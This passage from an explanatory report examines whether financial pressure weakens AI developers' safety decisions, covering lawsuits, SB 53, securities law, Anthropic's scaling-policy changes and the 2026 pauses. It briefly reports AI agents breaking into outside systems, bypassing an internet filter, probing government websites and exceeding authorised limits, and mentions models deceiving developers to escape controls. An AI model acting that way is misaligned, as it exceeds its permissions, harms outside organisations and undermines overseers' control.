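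The state wants a court order changing how OpenAI develops and tests models, and wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations, the company and the Foundation would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion. An order to monitor every dangerous test could matter more than either sum, because OpenAI would have to provide the staff and computing power regardless of its budget.

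OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November. No court had ruled on them by then.

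Other states have used similar laws. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that they put speed to market and commercial gain before users' safety. That suit concerns ChatGPT's effects on users rather than experiments with unreleased models, but unlike California's suit, it names the chief executive personally.

Private groups are trying the same route. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask a California court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They argue that the companies can't reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under this law and must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court has accepted that an organisation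 can meet the loss requirement by spending its own resources to counter an unfair practice. An order that bound every major developer would reduce their fear of losing customers to a less careful rival.

### Duties that don't depend on a company's purpose

Some laws require AI companies to disclose risks or protect staff whether or not their charters mention a public benefit. The table compares two of these laws with the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

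| Rule | Who can enforce it | Penalty | Effect on budgets, votes and conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California's law on frontier AI | The state's Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation | Companies must describe their internal governance, but the law sets no safety budget and no rules on votes or personal stakes |
| SB 53's whistleblower protection | The employee | A court order against retaliation, plus legal fees | Protects reports of serious danger, including danger caused by cuts or a conflict of interest |
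| Federal securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | Damages, fines and bans on serving as a director | Listed companies must disclose voting rights, leaders' shareholdings and many deals with insiders, but safety budgets only if they are important to investors |
| White House accord | Nobody, in court | None | Provides for a board committee and an outside auditor, who could examine budgets and conflicts |

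SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must not make materially false statements about their compliance. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

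The penalties are small compared with what a developer can gain by hurrying. In the earlier example, a six-month delay cost $8.4 billion. A company that broke its framework to avoid that delay would have to commit 8,400 violations before the maximum penalties equaled the amount it saved. Public embarrassment or a court case might deter the company more than the penalties would.

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls can also count, unless it does so in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might therefore not have to be reported.

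The whistleblower provisions cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state, to federal authorities or to managers with power to investigate, and the company can't lawfully punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and pass its reports to their directors at least every quarter, so the board gets information that doesn't depend on the executive who wants to launch. But a dangerous test may last only a weekend, and a quarterly report could reach the board after it is over.

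Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that three dismissed employees say OpenAI punished them for speaking out on safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. Under SB 53, an employee who shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal wins unless the company proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Her case under this law would be weaker if she had spoken only to a journalist, or if her job had nothing to do with safety.

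Illinois has passed a law on audits of AI developers. An audit can find a broken promise that no employee has reported, but its effect on financial pressure depends on what the auditor can examine. Auditors may discover that a company can't carry out its own framework if they see refused requests for staff and computing power, but they probably won't if they see only the finished safety reports.

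### What a listing adds

Investors gain strong rights when a company goes public. If a prospectus contains an important false statement, people who bought shares in the offering can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors are liable too unless they investigated with reasonable care. Suppose a developer claimed in its prospectus to test every model fully, skipped some tests and had an accident that cut its share price from $83 to $60. An investor who had bought 1,000 shares in the offering could claim up to $23,000. Accident victims who owned no shares would get nothing from that suit.

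Securities law mainly punishes companies for hiding a danger from investors, so a company can protect itself by disclosing it. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. An investor who read that warning would struggle to claim later that Anthropic had concealed the risk, but the warning doesn't oblige Anthropic to reduce the risk.

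Disclosure is more useful against conflicts of interest. A listed company must generally disclose deals above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest, so shareholders can see whether a director profits from a large chip order. These rules wouldn't necessarily reveal that the same director voted against a pause in training.

The SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in cases above $1 million. An employee whose information led to a $50 million penalty could receive $5 million to $15 million, more than the value of the shares many employees would risk by speaking up. The programme covers only breaches of securities law, so an employee who reported a reckless but fully disclosed experiment would get nothing.

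### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and creates no legal penalty, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

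The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI linked its November agreements with four outside assessors to the accord. The accord's board committees may add less. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety committees when they signed. A committee could be a bigger change at Meta and xAI, but Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk each have enough votes to replace directors who use the committee to obstruct them.

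A company that publicly claims to follow the accord could still create a legal obligation by accident. If it falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, an attorney general could sue it for misleading them, much as Bonta has sued OpenAI over its promises about testing. A company that signed the accord but said little about it would be harder to sue.

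## Whether financial pressure weakens safety decisions

Bonta's lawsuit blames the attack on Hugging Face on a culture at OpenAI that put growth before safety. Many critics believe something broader, that financial pressure makes AI companies' safety decisions worse. Their argument has four premises:

1. Funders gain when a company releases its models sooner.
2. Funders can press the company to hurry.
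3. The people who make safety decisions respond to that pressure.
4. Their response increases the risk of harm.

The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 per cent likely, given that the earlier ones are true, should think there is only a 41 per cent chance that all four are true.

### Whether funders want faster releases

Funders also lose money if an accident ruins the company. Suppose a company is worth $300 billion, and delaying a model for six months would cost it $8.4 billion, as in the earlier example. If the delay cut the chance of a ruinous accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, it would save investors $12 billion on average, so they should want it. If it cut the chance only to 3 per cent, it would save them $6 billion, which is less than the delay would cost, so they would do better financially to release the model on time.

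If the accident would also cause $500 billion of damage to other people, the second delay would save $16 billion in total, nearly twice its cost. Investors therefore have a financial reason to pay for some safety work, but not for all the work that would benefit the public.

Customers who pay for reliability can give investors another reason to be patient, and so can the stock market. On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after its listing, Anthropic announced a pause in releasing advanced models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped. The jump is evidence against the idea that investors always punish caution, but only weak evidence that they welcomed this pause. They may have taken it as a sign that the next model was unusually powerful, or reacted to other news.

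Some funders openly oppose slowing down AI development. Nvidia owns shares in Anthropic and supplies most of the chips used to train leading models, so it would probably sell fewer chips if the industry slowed. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Dario Amodei's concerns about the pace of development a "distraction". Huang also said that if experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down".

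### Whether the pressure comes from money or from rivals

A company with fixed computing bills loses money when it waits, so it can feel pressure from its funding even if no funder threatens it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors usually "price" speed rather than risk. They point to Anthropic's computing commitments and conclude that companies funded on this scale will be unable to slow down. That conclusion is too strong, since Anthropic paused its releases the month after they published it, despite Huang's opposition.

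Competition might also make a company hurry, regardless of who owns it. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger in cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers reversed it, and the shuttle broke apart, killing seven people. NASA had a schedule to keep, although it had no shareholders. Money may still have contributed, because Thiokol had a commercial reason to please NASA.

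Financial pressure and rivalry are hard to separate at an AI company. A developer that falls behind may lose customers, then investors and the money to buy chips. A nonprofit developer would need chips too, and its leaders might rush because they considered their rivals dangerous. If rivalry is the main cause of weaker safety decisions, changing who owns a company would help less than a rule that slowed every developer at once.

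### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

The most discussed example is a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Since September 2023, the policy had listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic had promised to pause development or release if it couldn't put those safeguards in place, but version 3.0 of the policy dropped that promise in February 2026.

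Anthropic's promise had never been absolute. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second let it do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic let many people believe that the promise was firm. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

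Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: it had found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards. It also blamed "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost. According to Semafor, an executive said it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

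Anthropic's stated reasons for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy concern rivals and governments rather than investors. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that declaring a model above one of the higher capability thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments.

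Karnofsky works at Anthropic and supports its decision, so his account is strong evidence that people who assess models feel commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence that they give in to it. He argues that removing the penalty makes honest assessment easier. That is probably true, and the public would learn more about the risk as a result, but it would also have less protection from it.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, which it said it had introduced at reasonable cost, and dropped the promise that might have stopped its work. Financial pressure could explain this, but so could practical difficulty. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, that calls the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible". Karnofsky also thinks a unilateral pause, perhaps lasting years, would have been a mistake even on safety grounds, because less careful companies would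 have continued.

Karnofsky openly weighs business costs, and wants safety policies to achieve the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He warns that expensive rules with small benefits turn people against safety work. This is a sensible way to choose between precautions if somebody estimates the benefits fairly. One commenter objected that people were ignoring obvious financial conflicts of interest. The commenter said that Dario Amodei was due to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, and that Karnofsky would benefit through his marriage to Daniela Amodei. Those stakes don't make Karnofsky's reasoning wrong, but they are a reason to check it carefully.

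Outside opinion was divided. Williams and Freund were negative at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise they had never expected Anthropic to keep. They suggested that Anthropic could still promise minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, to protect them from budget cuts. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi considers the change a broken commitment but thinks breaking it openly showed more integrity than doing so silently just before a release.

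The new policy replaced the promise with published goals and regular reports on risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those its competitors already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. That gives people without shares a say when competition is most likely to distort judgment. The policy remains easy to change, and Anthropic had revised it four more times by July 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect.

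### Whether haste makes AI more dangerous

Financial pressure may not make AI models more dangerous, even if it makes companies rush to release them. Early release can expose faults while a model is too weak to do much damage, and the revenue can pay for safety work. For example, Anthropic built an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards. It aimed for the system to match the outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but a company with less money might not have been able to attempt it.

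David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches in his three and a half years at OpenAI, resigned in October 2026. According to Asianet Newsable, he described "perpetual sprints" and argued that releasing systems and then improving their safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". He thinks the time for learning from released models is over, and wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where several layers of protection stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

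Robinson's job let him see how launches affected safety work, so his account is good evidence that haste weakened it. He says less about who caused the haste. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he described the problem as cultural and blamed people who had "succeeded through their extreme confidence". Overconfident leaders might take the same risks at a company funded by a charitable endowment. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

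The reasons for other departures vary. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which is clearly a complaint about making money. In the same week, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic and wrote of "pressures to set aside what matters most", which could refer to money, rivalry or something else. People who resign publicly are also unrepresentative, because employees who are content rarely explain in public why they stayed.

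### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed valuable work in 2026, including the training delay that Anthropic disclosed before its listing.

| When | What the company did | What came before it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face | At least two weeks of training |
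| August | Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | Several weeks of that training |
| September | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | An agent got past an internet filter | A "competitive cost" that OpenAI did not quantify |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | Poor results in internal tests | Sales of the new model |
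| By October | Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model | Worries about theft | More than a month |
| November | Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models | Worries that safeguards were falling behind | Sales of the next model, though the share price rose |

Three of these decisions followed incidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests after the Hugging Face attack and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. OpenAI attributed its September pause to an agent that had bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

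OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it to the public. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This decision is better evidence of caution than a pause after an attack, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch without waiting for customers to be harmed. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to shelve it.

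No regulator or governance body is publicly known to have ordered any of the six decisions, although OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had formally requested two delays before May. Executives may have acted voluntarily, or they may have expected lawsuits and investigations if they continued.

The pauses show that companies can stop despite pressure from investors and computing bills. Financial pressure may still keep companies from being careful until an incident makes continuing expensive too. After its agents had attacked another company, OpenAI risked losing customers and facing legal action, so a pause may have been in its financial interest. The better test is whether a company will accept a large loss before anything has gone wrong.

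Anthropic's November pause comes closer to that test. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. Amodei (2026) announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argues that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. According to Hindustan Times, he had promised on the day of the listing not to "bend to either business or political pressure", and the pause is the first real evidence that he meant it.

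Given the timing, Anthropic may have paused because it had just raised enough money to afford to wait, or because it had already sold its shares and the pause could no longer reduce the offer price. Nolan reports that Anthropic was also facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates. A pause in general release does not necessarily stop a company from training a model or using it internally, which can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

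OpenAI and Anthropic both want rules that would bind their rivals. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI complains it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards, and believes shared standards would stop careful companies from losing ground. Anthropic plans to publish proposals on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). These requests fit the view that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. But both companies are market leaders, and strict standards could also make it harder for newcomers to catch up.

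### What would show that money was the cause

One way to test whether financial pressure weakens safety decisions is to compare the same kind of decision before and after a company's funding changes. Suppose a developer spent 60 days testing each major model before the company went public and 40 days afterwards, while a rival with unchanged funding went from 55 days to 45 over the same period. The rival's drop suggests that the developer's testing time would have fallen by about 10 days anyway, so going public might explain the other 10.

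Anthropic's listing makes this comparison possible, but a company releases only a few major models a year, so one unusual model could change the result. The attack on Hugging Face also affected safety decisions across the industry just before Anthropic listed. If testing took longer in 2027, a researcher would struggle to tell whether the listing or the attack was the cause.

Minutes that recorded the reasons for a decision would be more direct evidence. If a board shortened a test because an investor's payment depended on the launch date, the minutes could show that. But directors who expect lawyers to read the minutes may instead write "competitive position", which is too vague to show whether the payment influenced them. Bonta's lawsuit might uncover franker messages, since people often write more freely before they expect a dispute.

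Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. Outsiders could then see whether checking time shrank when a company took on new debts or a new investor. The figures wouldn't show how thorough the checks were, and a company could lengthen the checking time without adding staff.

Researchers could also compare companies with different owners, such as DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. But with so few companies, it would be hard to separate the effect of ownership from differences in leaders, products and computing power. Older industries have more firms and longer safety records.

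### Nursing homes, reactors and airlines

Some of the best evidence that owners can make a service more dangerous comes from American nursing homes. Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them within several years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) examined what happened to patients when such firms bought nursing homes. The homes took in healthier patients after the purchase, so simply comparing death rates would have made the new owners look better than they were. The study corrected for this using patients' distance from each kind of home, since people tend to choose one nearby.

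"Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare: Private Equity Investment in Nursing Homes" estimates that private equity ownership raised short-stay Medicare patients' risk of dying within 90 days by about 11 per cent. If 150 of every 1,000 such patients would otherwise have died, about 17 more would die. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell, which helps explain the result. The estimate assumes that patients' distance from nursing homes affected deaths only through which home they chose, and it doesn't cover long-term residents.

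Evidence from nuclear power suggests that financial pressure doesn't always weaken safety. After American states restructured their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that earned market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those the utilities kept. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and by some measures it improved. A likely reason is that an unplanned shutdown costs an independent owner a lot of money, so the owner profits from preventing faults. None of these reactors melted down, so the data covered only fairly minor events and can't show whether the sales changed the risk of a catastrophe.

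A shortage of money may weaken safety more than the desire for profit does. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents and incidents, especially if they were small. An airline that is short of cash may put off maintenance or training. But bad management could cause both low profits and accidents, so the link doesn't prove that low profits made flying more dangerous.

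These results are consistent because the owners faced different financial pressures. Nursing home owners could save money on staff without losing much income, while reactor owners lost income as soon as a fault stopped production. An AI company is more like a reactor owner when a fault makes its product unreliable and customers leave, but more like a nursing home owner when it cuts research into dangers that customers can't see, or that might harm outsiders years later.

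Differences in regulation also limit the comparison. Government inspectors monitored nursing homes, reactors and airlines, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own staff at reactors. AI companies face no comparable inspection in the United States, so good results under private ownership of reactors may not carry over to them. None of the studies can measure the loss of control over a very capable AI system, which has no equivalent in the record of those industries.
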